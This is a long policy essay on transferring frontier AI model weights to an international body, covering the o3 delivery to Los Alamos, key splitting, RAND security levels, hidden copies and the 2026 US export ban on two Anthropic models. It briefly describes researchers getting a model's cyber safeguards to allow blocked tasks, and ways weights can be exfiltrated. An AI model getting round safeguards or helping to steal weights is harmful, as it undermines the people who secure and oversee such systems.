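In May 2025 an OpenAI representative, accompanied by armed guards, brought the weights of o3 to Los Alamos National Laboratory in locked metal briefcases. The weights of o3, then one of OpenAI's most capable models, were for installation on the laboratory's Venado supercomputer. Vox reported this in *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, whose reporter visited the laboratory the following January.

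The companies and the laboratory had announced the plan in advance. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*, scientists at the three American weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, would share the model. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) confirmed in August that o3 was running on Venado and that the machine had moved to a classified network, but did not describe how the weights had arrived.

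OpenAI's o3 is the nearest public example of a frontier model moving into a state's secret facilities. The transfer was easy because OpenAI kept its own copy and went on selling access to the model. An international body taking over a secret program would want the former owner to keep nothing, and delivering the weights in briefcases does not ensure that.

### What has to move

A 10-gigabit-per-second network link can copy a one-terabyte model in about 13 minutes. Anthropic describes its own weights as "multi-terabyte", and three terabytes would take 40 minutes on the same link.

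Companies use the large size of model weights as a defense against theft. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights, so a thief needs more time and is easier to notice. At a limit of 10 megabits a second, for example, one terabyte would take more than nine days to transfer. The limit slows only someone who has to get past the owner's network controls, since the owner can lift it or copy the weights to a drive.

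The weights are also only part of what the body would need:

- **Code and methods.** Training a successor takes software and a great deal of know-how. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, point out that such knowledge sits in source code, documents, messages, experimental systems and people's heads, and that nobody can isolate it as a single file. A brief conversation can be enough to pass some of it on.
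- **Training data.** RAND (2024), an American research organization, repeated a rumor that GPT-4's training data came to more than 10 terabytes. Developers collect much of their data from public sources and buy some of it, so the body might have to renegotiate licenses.
- **Earlier versions.** Developers save copies of a model as they train it. A copy from before the safety training may be more willing to help with dangerous requests than the finished model.
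- **Fine-tuned copies.** These are versions that someone has trained further on a narrower set of data, such as military documents.
- **Distilled models.** These are models, usually smaller ones, that developers train to imitate the original's answers. They have different weights but much of the same ability.

Some copies of a model's weights are likely to be held by other organizations. Anthropic sells access to Claude Opus 4.6 through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so copies of its weights are probably stored in data centers that Anthropic does not own. RAND lists extra, less secure copies as one way thieves get past an otherwise good security system.

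Los Alamos's copy of o3 could quickly diverge from OpenAI's. The move to a classified network has already cut off some unclassified research projects that had been using Venado. The laboratory holds data from more than 1,000 American nuclear tests, which Vox describes as material for training AI. If the laboratory trains its copy on weapon data, OpenAI's uncleared staff will not be allowed to examine the new version. A government preparing a transfer would need to list every such version, where it is and which secrets went into it. With the weights alone, the international body could run the model but would struggle to improve it.

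### Forethought's nine founders

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a working note by the research organization Forethought, proposes a way for several states to hold model weights jointly. The proposal is modeled on Intelsat, the organization that states set up to run communications satellites. Forethought warns that many of the details in the note, which includes a draft treaty, are probably wrong.

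The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four are essential to making advanced chips. Taiwan is also essential, but Forethought leaves it out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later. The founders would hire one or more AI companies to do the development work.

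Countries would vote in proportion to their ownership. The United States would own 52 percent and the other eight founders 15 percent between them. Forethought would reserve 10 percent for countries that accept limits on their own training runs, and sell the remaining 23 percent to other states and to companies, although companies would get no votes. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of at least six of the nine founders.

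The requirement for six founders matters more than the vote count. If companies bought the whole 23 percent, only 77 percent of the shares would carry votes. The United States would have 52 of those 77, or 67.5 percent, just over two-thirds. Unless the treaty counted votes differently, the American government could then win the vote on a major decision by itself, and only the founder requirement would stop it.

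Forethought proposes that, "if technically feasible", the project encrypt the model weights and distribute parts to the founders, so that nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. This is meant to stop the United States from taking over the data centers and keeping the model for itself. The data centers would be located in several of the founders' countries, and the founders would also have kill switches for them.

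### Dividing the key

Cutting the file of weights into nine pieces would let each holder read a ninth of the model, and the loss of one piece would damage the whole. Threshold secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, avoids both problems by dividing the key that decrypts the weights instead of the file.

Suppose the key is the number 7 and any two holders should be able to recover it. The person who divides the key draws a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, with a slope chosen at random, say 3. One holder gets the point 1 across and 10 up, and another gets the point 2 across and 13 up. Together they can draw the line and see that it crosses the axis at 7. Either holder alone has only one point, and lines through one point can cross the axis at any height.

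A six-of-nine key works in the same way, with a more complicated curve:

1. A computer encrypts the weights with a random key of 256 bits, or 32 bytes. Without the key, the encrypted file is useless.
2. The computer treats the key as a number S and picks five more random numbers, a₁ to a₅. Together they define the curve f(x) = S + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵. The arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime number, so that the size of a share gives nothing away.
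3. Each founder gets one point on the curve: the first gets f(1), the second f(2), and so on up to f(9). The computer then erases S, the other five numbers and its record of the shares.
4. To decrypt the weights, any six founders combine their points. Exactly one curve of this kind passes through six points, and its value at zero is the key.

Five founders who pool their shares learn nothing about the key. For every possible key, exactly one curve passes through their five points and that key, so all keys remain equally likely, however much computing power the founders have.

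If decryption takes six of the nine founders, any four can block it by refusing, since only five would be left. With a threshold of t, 10 − t founders can block it. A higher threshold makes collusion harder, but it makes obstruction easier and lost shares more serious. With a threshold of six, the body could lose three shares and still decrypt the weights, but losing four would lock them permanently unless another copy existed.

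Only the encryption key needs to be divided. Each share must be at least as long as the secret it protects, so dividing a one-terabyte file would create nine shares of a terabyte each. If the key is divided instead, every founder can store the full encrypted file and a share of about 32 bytes, which would fit on a slip of paper.

The scheme does not match Forethought's voting rules. The founders hold equal shares of the key, so any six of the other eight could decrypt the weights without the United States. An American government would be unlikely to accept that. The designers could instead require the American share plus shares from five of the other eight. The United States would then have a veto but could not act alone. The other founders might also ask for vetoes, and if all nine had one, any one government could prevent decryption.

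Changes in membership are also difficult to handle. If a founder left, the others could re-encrypt the weights with a new key, but anyone who had saved the old encrypted file could still open it with six of the old shares. The body would therefore have to trust founders to destroy their old shares.

### Weights in use

A divided key protects model weights only in storage, because the machine has to decrypt them to run the model. Once six founders have agreed to start a model, whoever controls the servers may be able to copy its weights without asking anyone again. Cryptographers can compute on encrypted data, but these methods are far too slow for a large model.

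The usual answer is confidential computing, in which the chip keeps data encrypted in memory and decrypts it only inside a protected part of the processor that even the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read. The chip can also sign a statement of which software it is running. Founders could check this statement before sending their shares to the chip, and refuse if someone had changed the software.

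The experts RAND interviewed overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step for protecting weights. In mid-2024 RAND considered the technology feasible in the near term but not yet ready for production use. Researchers have since published more ways to extract secrets from protected chips, some of which require physical access to the machine. An international body's data center would stand on some state's soil, and that state could gain physical access to the machines if it chose to.

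The founders would trust the chip's signed statement because the manufacturer had put a signing key into the chip at the factory. If the manufacturer were American, the other founders would depend on an American company, and on the American government not forcing it to sign false statements. They could have their own experts review the design and test randomly chosen chips, as inspectors do with other equipment, but checking that a finished chip matches its design is difficult. A weakness in the chip or its signing key would affect all the founders at once, however carefully each guarded its share.

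The founders could reduce the danger by limiting how much data leaves the building. RAND's measures for stronger security include hardware that caps the output rate, so that a machine can send text to users but would take a very long time to send a terabyte. Some of RAND's experts considered such caps extremely useful, while others thought they would not work and would seriously hamper legitimate use. Even if they work, caps would do more against hackers and dishonest employees than against a host government that could send in soldiers.

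### The copy the old owner keeps

Encryption cannot secure copies of the weights made before the international body existed. Even an honest former owner cannot prove that it kept none, because that would require searching every place where someone could hide a drive.

Cryptographers have a way to prove that a device holds no copy of the weights. An inspector fills its entire memory with random data and asks for all of it back. If the device returns the data correctly, it had no room left for anything else. The test depends on knowing the device's true capacity, and it cannot rule out copies on other devices.

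#### Supervised deletion

Inspectors could still watch the former owner wipe its servers and compare the wiped machines with the records of where copies had been. This check would depend heavily on the quality of the records, and those a program had kept for years for its own protection would be harder to fake than an inventory it wrote for the inspectors. From its second security level upward, RAND recommends that organizations monitor copies of the weights across their networks. Anthropic aims to have central records of all its critical development work by January 2027, so that it can detect theft or sabotage.

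Supervised deletion would be fairly good at finding forgotten copies, and perhaps at finding an employee who had taken one. It would be much weaker against a government that had decided to cheat, because the government would control the records. The best safeguard against that is probably that a secret copy is of little use unless people run it, and any of them could report it to the international body. The body could encourage reports by offering protection and a job to anyone who made one.

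#### Training a new model

The body could also treat the old weights as lost and train its own model in a facility that its members monitor jointly. It could create the encryption key inside the facility, so that no readable copy of the new weights ever existed outside. Members could also inspect the training, which would help address the worry that the former owner might have trained the inherited model to favor its interests in ways that are hard to detect.

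Training a new model would be expensive, since the leading training run of 2026 was projected to cost $1.1 billion. Forethought proposes funding runs three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, partly to stay well ahead of everyone else. Even then, the former owner would still have a copy of the old model and staff who knew how to train another. Forethought's draft treaty addresses this by requiring members to get approval for any training run above 10²⁷ calculations, a limit that the project could change. Enforcing this rule would require monitoring chips.

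#### Waiting

Better models would probably overtake a hidden copy of the weights quickly. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report described Claude Opus 4.6 as its best model, and by August the company was assessing the risks of a more capable one, Claude Mythos 5. The February report also lists nineteen Claude models since the first in March 2023, or roughly one every two months. Many of them were smaller, cheaper models that never led the field, so the best model changes less often than that. Still, a copy hidden on the day of a transfer might well be behind the best commercial models within six months.

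A model that can help someone make a biological weapon can still do so after a better model exists, although defenses may have improved by then. Running a model also takes much less hardware than training it. The Venado supercomputer, with 2,560 of Nvidia's combined CPU-GPU processors, was enough to give scientists at three laboratories access to OpenAI's o3.

A state that kept a hidden copy could also fine-tune it or use it to help develop a successor. Anthropic thinks it plausible that by early 2027 its systems could fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large teams of top researchers in fields such as AI. If that happens, a state with enough chips could use a hidden copy of such a system to automate or speed up its own AI research.

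Forethought wants a joint project mainly because it could slow down or pause at dangerous moments. The most serious objection is that a copy of the weights hidden by the former owner would not become outdated during a pause. The international body would have to choose between pausing safely and staying ahead of that copy. It would probably need to monitor large computing clusters in the former owner's territory during any pause, and accept that a small amount of secret use would go unnoticed.

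### How well anyone can guard weights

The new owner would also have to keep others from stealing the weights. RAND's 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, is still the usual vocabulary for discussing this. Its authors interviewed about thirty experts, listed 38 ways to steal weights, and defined five security levels by the kind of attacker that each would probably stop:

| Level | Attackers it would probably stop | Some of the measures it adds |
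|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access logs, multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centers |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Several people must approve access; software that makes copying difficult |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading intelligence agencies | Confidential computing, hardware limits on output, four independent layers of security |
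| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

The last two levels, SL4 and SL5, differ in the effort an attack requires. RAND estimated that the top state groups could carry out more than 100 operations a year of the kind SL4 should stop, but only a handful of the kind SL5 is meant to stop. The weights of the world's leading secret program would surely be among the targets of that handful. In 2024 RAND concluded that SL5 was "currently not possible", and that ordinary commercial products could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state.

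The experts disagreed most about the upper security levels. Some thought SL3 would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system would seriously hinder the strongest states. They also disagreed about access to the weights, with some insisting on cutting the number of people to the low tens and others considering that unnecessary or impractical. Both positions are compatible with RAND's advice to give most researchers software that lets them experiment on a model without being able to copy it.

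The security Anthropic claims in 2026 is well below SL5. Its February risk report says that it protects its most sensitive models against most attackers who do not work for a state, including criminal groups and corporate spies. The standard excludes state programs that specifically target the company and "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who have lasting access to the systems that process weights or can request temporary access. This is roughly RAND's third level without much of its protection against insiders. Anthropic (2026) records on its policy page that it widened the exclusion for insiders in May 2025, having previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised.

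Anthropic is aware of the gap. According to the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the 2026 version of the company's policy recommends that the industry protect weights even against a company's own chief executive, and refers to RAND's SL4. Anthropic's safety roadmap of May 2026 set July 2027 as the target for a major hardening of its systems. In the roadmap, the company also doubts that isolated networks are feasible within the next one to two years and says it cannot promise a specific level of protection against future attackers. Models are also becoming better at hacking. According to a security blogger's reading of the company's latest assessment, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), offensive cyber abilities were the biggest reason for changes in it, including in its appendix on weight security.

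A classified program might do better than this. Venado is cut off from the internet and housed in a guarded weapons laboratory, and its users have clearances. But the laboratory received a finished model and only has to run it, while training a new frontier model involves many more people and machines. RAND also thought that serving customers from a system at SL5, its highest security level, would need further research. An international body that sold access to its models to pay its costs would therefore find it hard to reach that level.

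If the program began with a company's model, then before the government took over, the weights had probably spent months under protection that the company did not consider adequate against states. The international body would have to allow for the possibility that a rival already had them. Similarly, the Soviet Union already had much of the secret information that American planners in 1946 meant to release last.

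### Whether more members make theft easier

Forethought lists weaker security as a disadvantage of an international project compared with a purely American one, because more parties would be involved. RAND's experts agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk, and each new member brings more officials and contractors, along with a security service that can make mistakes. A spy can target whichever member is most careless. Britain cleared Klaus Fuchs, a Soviet spy, for Los Alamos, and the Netherlands took until 1979 to tell its Urenco partners about A. Q. Khan, who had stolen centrifuge designs.

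But Forethought also gives reasons to expect that an international project's weights would be less likely to be stolen. If the project were the only one developing frontier AI, guards would have fewer places to protect. Countries outside it would get cheap access to its models and a share of the profits, so they would have less to gain and more to lose from stealing the weights. Talented people might accept strict security rules more readily for a project that no single country controlled. The last two points are guesses about motives, and a rival that wanted military superiority would not be satisfied with a share of the profits.

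Much of the disagreement goes away if the members' key shares are considered separately from the places where the model runs. If a foreign intelligence agency had an independent 20 percent chance of penetrating each of nine countries and needed six key shares, it would succeed about 0.3 percent of the time. If each country also ran its own data center with readable weights, the agency would need to penetrate only one, and its chance of success would rise to about 87 percent. The 20 percent is an invented figure, and real chances would not be independent, because the same software flaw could expose several countries. But whatever the exact number, spreading key shares among more holders makes theft harder, while adding working copies makes it easier.

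This suggests giving shares of the key to many members while running the model in as few places as possible. Forethought's plan to spread data centers among the founders conflicts with the second part, but it addresses a real risk, since the American government could seize all the machines if they were all in the United States. The founders would have to decide whether they were more worried about an outside thief or the host. One compromise would be two or three sites in different countries, each with guards and engineers from several members. This would give a thief few targets and prevent a host that seized one site from getting the others.

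## The June 2026 ban on foreign access to two Anthropic models

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to its two most capable AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees and lasted eighteen days. An international body whose staff of many nationalities worked on American models would be subject to the same export laws.

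### From the executive order to the letter

President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2. It told agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models could carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order expressly did not authorize a mandatory license for releasing AI models.

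Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later, on June 9. Both are the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards against uses such as hacking, while Mythos 5 lacked some of those safeguards and went only to a limited group of customers. Amazon researchers reportedly got Fable 5 to perform cybersecurity tasks that its safeguards should have blocked. According to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the administration about this on June 11.

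Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter at 5:21 p.m. the next day. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that the company needed a license to transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, says the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary. Anthropic reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply. It disabled both models for all customers that evening.

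### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

Lutnick cited two legal grounds: a law that lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and a rule on goods that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

Officials gave further reasons outside the letter. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration said that Amazon had raised concerns about Fable 5's safeguards and that Anthropic had not responded seriously. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that a senior White House official told Politico anonymously that the controls were "a last resort" and that officials had first spent hours pleading with the company to cooperate.

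Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) disputes how serious the problem was. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a technique that amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The flaws it found were minor and already known, and Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. Outside testers, including the American and British governments, had attacked Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and none had found a general way to defeat them. Anthropic conceded somebody probably would eventually. It thought the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

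Both accounts come from interested parties. Anthropic had recently filed for a stock market listing, and the official was defending a decision that had surprised the industry. More than 80 cybersecurity specialists supported the company in an open letter, which is some evidence that the threat was overstated. But the Commerce Department never published its evidence, so outsiders cannot determine whether it was. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to.

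### The partial return and the end of the ban

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on June 15. On June 26 Lutnick exempted a list of approved organizations from the license requirement, but only for Mythos 5. He withdrew the rest of the controls on June 30. The changes affected customers and Anthropic's foreign staff differently:

| Dates | What customers could use | What Anthropic's foreign staff could use without a license |
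|---|---|---|
| June 9–12 | Fable 5; Mythos 5 for a limited group | Both |
| June 12–26 | Neither | Neither |
| June 26–30 | Mythos 5, at approved organizations | Mythos 5 |
| From July 1 | Fable 5; Mythos 5 at approved American organizations | Both |

Oddly, the version with fewer safeguards came back first, for approved users. This order makes sense if the government was mainly worried about who the users were, since it knew the organizations on its list but not the public.

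In return, according to the Atlantic Council, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks proactively, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. The two sides negotiated in private. The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* points out that nothing about the episode appeared in the Federal Register, where the government normally publishes its rules.

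### Why a nationality rule shut everyone out

Anthropic turned the models off for everyone because it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". The letter did not order a general shutdown.

Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough. The letter covered a French engineer in Boston because of her nationality and, on the government's reading, an American in Paris because of his location. Many requests also come from software. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that companies build the models into internal tools and autonomous agents, which their foreign employees may use indirectly. Anthropic would therefore have had to rely on its customers to check their staff. It could not have arranged that in an evening, and it faced criminal penalties for mistakes.

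A classified program could apply such a rule much more easily, because it would have a few thousand known users whose citizenship was already on file. It could lock out its foreign staff within minutes and keep running. An international body with computers on American soil could do the same, so an order like the one of June 12 would probably shut out part of its workforce while the rest kept working.

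### Who counted as foreign

Accounts of the ban disagree about whether it covered permanent residents of the United States. Anthropic used the phrase "any foreign national", which in ordinary English includes them, and Cyber Security News reported in *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* that the order applied to the company's "non-citizen" employees.

Lutnick's letter used the term "foreign person", which the export regulations define. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* traces the term to section 772.1, under which citizens and lawful permanent residents are not foreign persons. A German researcher with a green card could therefore have kept using the models, while a colleague on an H-1B work visa would have needed a license. The restriction depended only on legal status, whereas American officials during the Second World War had accepted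 British assurances about individual scientists, which was a weak check but at least concerned the person.

### Foreign staff during the eighteen days

Little is publicly known about how the ban affected foreign employees' work. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* says that Anthropic kept its foreign-person employees from using the models. The Financial Express' *Claude Fable’s Indian origin CTO and CPO legally locked out* reported that the company had not commented on internal access. The newspaper listed executives and researchers it believed were affected, but it guessed largely from where people came from and would have been wrong about anyone who had become a citizen or a permanent resident.

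There is no public count of the people who lost access or list of the projects that stopped. The letter named only two models, so foreign staff could presumably keep working on the company's others. But a foreign researcher who had helped build Fable 5's safeguards could not legally have tested a repair on the model until June 30, so the ban may have slowed work on the flaw that prompted it.

According to The Information, as relayed by Just Security, officials had considered barring foreign employees of American laboratories from frontier models even before the letter, but dropped the proposal from the June executive order after the industry objected.

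### Whether using a model releases technology

The deemed-export rule applies only when someone releases controlled technology to a foreign person. The Commerce Department treated letting someone use Fable 5 as a release, but there are several reasons to doubt that it is one.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, says the department had consistently taken the opposite view of cloud software. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it found that using a program on someone else's server is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters think the department lacks that power now.

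A person who sends Fable 5 a question gets an answer, not the weights or the code. According to Harvard Law Review, the department said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing. The regulations also exempt object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from the deemed-export rule, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out the source code from it.

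The Commerce Department's best reply is that outsiders can train their own model to imitate Fable 5's answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of distillation. If a model trained on enough answers can reproduce much of the original's ability, access gives away part of the technology. But the same argument would apply to object code, which the regulations exempt.

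A narrower theory is that particular answers are controlled technology. If a model explained how to produce a listed toxin and the explanation was not already public, showing it to a foreign person could be an export. An article in Just Security defends a version of this theory, which seems the soundest basis for some control, but it would justify restricting certain answers, not a whole model.

The department also had trouble showing that the model was a controlled item. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and Mayer Brown notes that Lutnick's letter did not identify any such item. The rule on military intelligence applies to a short list of countries, but Lutnick used it against citizens of every country.

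On June 23 Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. The department withdrew the order a week later, so a court may never rule on it. Free speech could be another obstacle to future controls. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but thinks any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway.

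The government's case is much stronger for people who handle the weights. According to the Harvard Law Review, giving someone the weights is probably a release. An international body's engineers would have to handle weights to train and repair models, so they would need licenses or an exemption even if Commerce lost the argument about ordinary users.

### Where the 70 percent figure comes from

In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) write that the foreign-born share of technical staff at the leading laboratories "runs up to 70 percent". They conclude that a ban on foreign nationals locks most of the laboratories' engineers out of their own best models.

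They do not name a source for the figure. It resembles an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cited by Just Security, that roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers based in the United States were foreign-born *or foreign-educated* as of July 2023. But that estimate covers leading researchers, many of whom work at universities, rather than laboratory staff. It also includes Americans who studied abroad, and immigrants who have since become citizens or permanent residents, whom the June letter did not cover.

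Just Security says that figures for individual companies are not public. If 70 percent of a laboratory's technical staff were foreign-born and half of those had citizenship or a green card, the ban would have applied to 35 percent of the technical staff. The half is an assumption, but the example shows that the real share could be well below the one in the headlines.

Better data exist on where researchers studied. MacroPolo, a research group that tracks AI talent, found that 38 percent of the researchers who published at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading AI conferences had taken their first degree in China, up from 29 percent five years earlier. It also found that 72 percent of China-educated AI researchers now work at American institutions. Exclusion would therefore harm the laboratories even if it affected only a minority of staff, and the people hardest to license would be among those the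 laboratories most want.

### Alternatives to exclusion

Companies that make aircraft, weapons and computer chips have employed foreigners under the deemed-export rule for decades. Their main tool is a technology control plan, a written procedure that sets out who may see controlled technology and under what conditions. The Commerce Department looks for six elements in such a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, staff screening, training and self-evaluation.

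An AI laboratory would have to change the part on information security. An aircraft company can log who opened a drawing, but a model can produce controlled information that was never in a file. Just Security therefore recommends that laboratories log what employees ask their internal models and what the models answer. The drawback is that researchers would work under constant recording, and someone would have to review the records.

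**Individual vetting** is usually part of such a plan. Just Security proposes adjusting it to the damage a person could do:

| What the employee can do | Suggested check |
|---|---|
| Ordinary work, with no special access | Immigration status and government watch lists |
| Query unreleased models, or run tests on weapons and hacking | Review of travel, continuing contacts and business ties with certain countries |
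| Move raw weights or disable safeguards | Detailed questionnaire, review of foreign influence and finances, continuous vetting |

The second check is based on American arms-export rules, under which nationality alone does not always bar a person from defense technology. It places little burden on most employees but is intrusive for a few. It can also conflict with employment law. In California, where most of the laboratories have their headquarters, an employer that hires an outside firm to investigate someone must get the person's written permission and tell them they have a right to request the report. A counterintelligence specialist told the Senate that this can prevent checks for foreign influence, because no one wants a suspected agent to see the report.

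The government could do the sensitive part of vetting itself and send the company only a recommendation. A presidential memorandum from June directs the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with AI companies, which could include help with vetting. But if the company received only a recommendation, the employee would be unable to see or answer the evidence. An international body would face the same difficulty when a member had secret intelligence about a suspected spy.

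Some employees would still need a license. Each application covers one employee, who must stay away from the controlled work until the government decides. Citizens of many allied countries qualify for exceptions, but Chinese citizens do not, and the policy under the arms-export rules is to refuse them licenses. Just Security suggests excluding them from tests meant to draw out weapons information, while letting them use the models for other work.

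**Staged access** admits whole organizations in turn. Lutnick's exemption of June 26 covered the approved organizations "and their foreign national employees", so nobody had to apply separately for each person. This is probably the quickest way to admit the staff of an international body under existing law, since one letter could cover forty nationalities. But Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", so a permanent institution would need its exemption in a treaty or statute. It would still need clearances for anything classified.

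Staged access also has a commercial cost. The government decides which companies get a new model first, and after going through such reviews, OpenAI said they were not sustainable. Foreign customers may also turn to other suppliers. Graylin and Rosenwasser describe the release of an open Chinese model on June 13 as a response to the ban, but its developer, Z.ai, must have finished the model before the ban and can only have adjusted the marketing.

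### Licenses and biological safety tests

Export law can get in the way of safety work even when the government has not singled out a model. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, describe how a company tests whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Evaluators ask it to design pathogen sequences, write laboratory protocols and discuss weapon ideas at length, then document what it got right and how easily they got past its safeguards.

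Many of the best evaluators are Canadian, British or European. If a Canadian at an American laboratory designs prompts about making ricin, a plant toxin, the work may involve technology that the Commerce Department controls. If an American evaluator shows a British colleague test results on weaponizing anthrax, the State Department's stricter arms rules may apply. One round of testing can therefore require several permissions from two agencies. Each permission can take a month or more, but competition pushes companies to finish testing in weeks. A company can delay the model's release, use only American testers or risk breaking the law.

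The problem is smaller for some allies. Commerce requires no license to share certain biological technology with citizens of the 43-nation Australia Group, which includes most Western allies. The arms rules have exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia, but these exclude biological agents. Both agencies can also issue authorizations that last several years, so a laboratory could get permissions for a stable team before it had a model to test, but not for a specialist hired at short notice.

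OpenAI asked the White House in October 2025 for a general authorization to test for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Bloomfield and colleagues support narrow exemptions for approved organizations that screen their staff and keep records. They also credit the present law with encouraging companies to test their models, since a company could be liable for giving controlled information to foreign users.

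A Commerce Department exception covers international organizations that work with the United States or an allied government on biodefense or stopping the spread of weapons. An international AI body's safety tests might qualify, but the exception is for official use, so it probably would not cover a body that sold access to its models. Nuclear-related safety tests would face greater obstacles because the results may be Restricted Data.

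### The unpublished framework and Britain's testers

The executive order gave agencies until August 1 to design the voluntary testing framework. On August 3 the White House said the framework was finished but would not disclose its contents. According to Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, the framework is not classified, but its tests and the thresholds for covered models are. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, wrote that the framework was still unpublished on October 13 and called it a "de facto" licensing system. He said it was unclear which models it covers, who has seen it and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

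The order's wording suggests a delay rather than a prohibition. Developers would give the American government access before "other trusted partners", which could include an ally's testers. But the order does not mention foreign governments, and the framework may be stricter than the order.

The ban soon affected Britain's AI Security Institute, which the government set up in 2023 and which tests models before release under voluntary agreements with their developers. The institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards. In September its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute did not have Anthropic's newer Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had said that no organization outside the United States had it. The institute had, however, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

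Later that month Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models until the American government had tested them. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, an official said this had been the policy with every new frontier model. It was formally a request, but after June both companies knew that the government could restrict a model within hours, so they had good reason to comply.

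The administration changed its mind within weeks. On October 11 the Telegraph reported that developers could again share models with the institute before release, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not name all of them, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, so it is unclear whether Mythos 5.1 was included.

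In NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, Narayan is cautious about how long the arrangement will last, saying that anyone who relies on another country's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Britain needed ministerial lobbying to regain access, despite having a close intelligence relationship with the United States and the best-funded government testing agency in the field. Most members of an international body would have less influence in Washington, so they would probably want the treaty to guarantee their right to test a model and a fixed number of days to do so before release.

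## Controlled hardware on foreign soil: the F-35 and AI data centers

The June ban took effect within hours because Anthropic's models ran on servers the company could switch off. A supplier has less power over a machine it has already delivered to another country. The F-35 fighter and the data centers American companies are helping to build abroad show how much control the United States keeps over such hardware. An international body with machines in the United States would have the opposite problem, because the host would hold hardware belonging to many states.

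### Who controls an F-35

Eight countries joined the United States in paying to develop the F-35, a stealth fighter built by the American company Lockheed Martin. Britain paid the most of the eight, about $2 billion. The partners make parts, own the jets they buy and fly them under their own command. But in 2009 the program's international director said no partner would receive the source code, the readable form of the software, which engineers need to change it. Britain had threatened to leave in 2006 over American limits on shared technology, but stayed after Washington promised that Britain could operate its jets independently.

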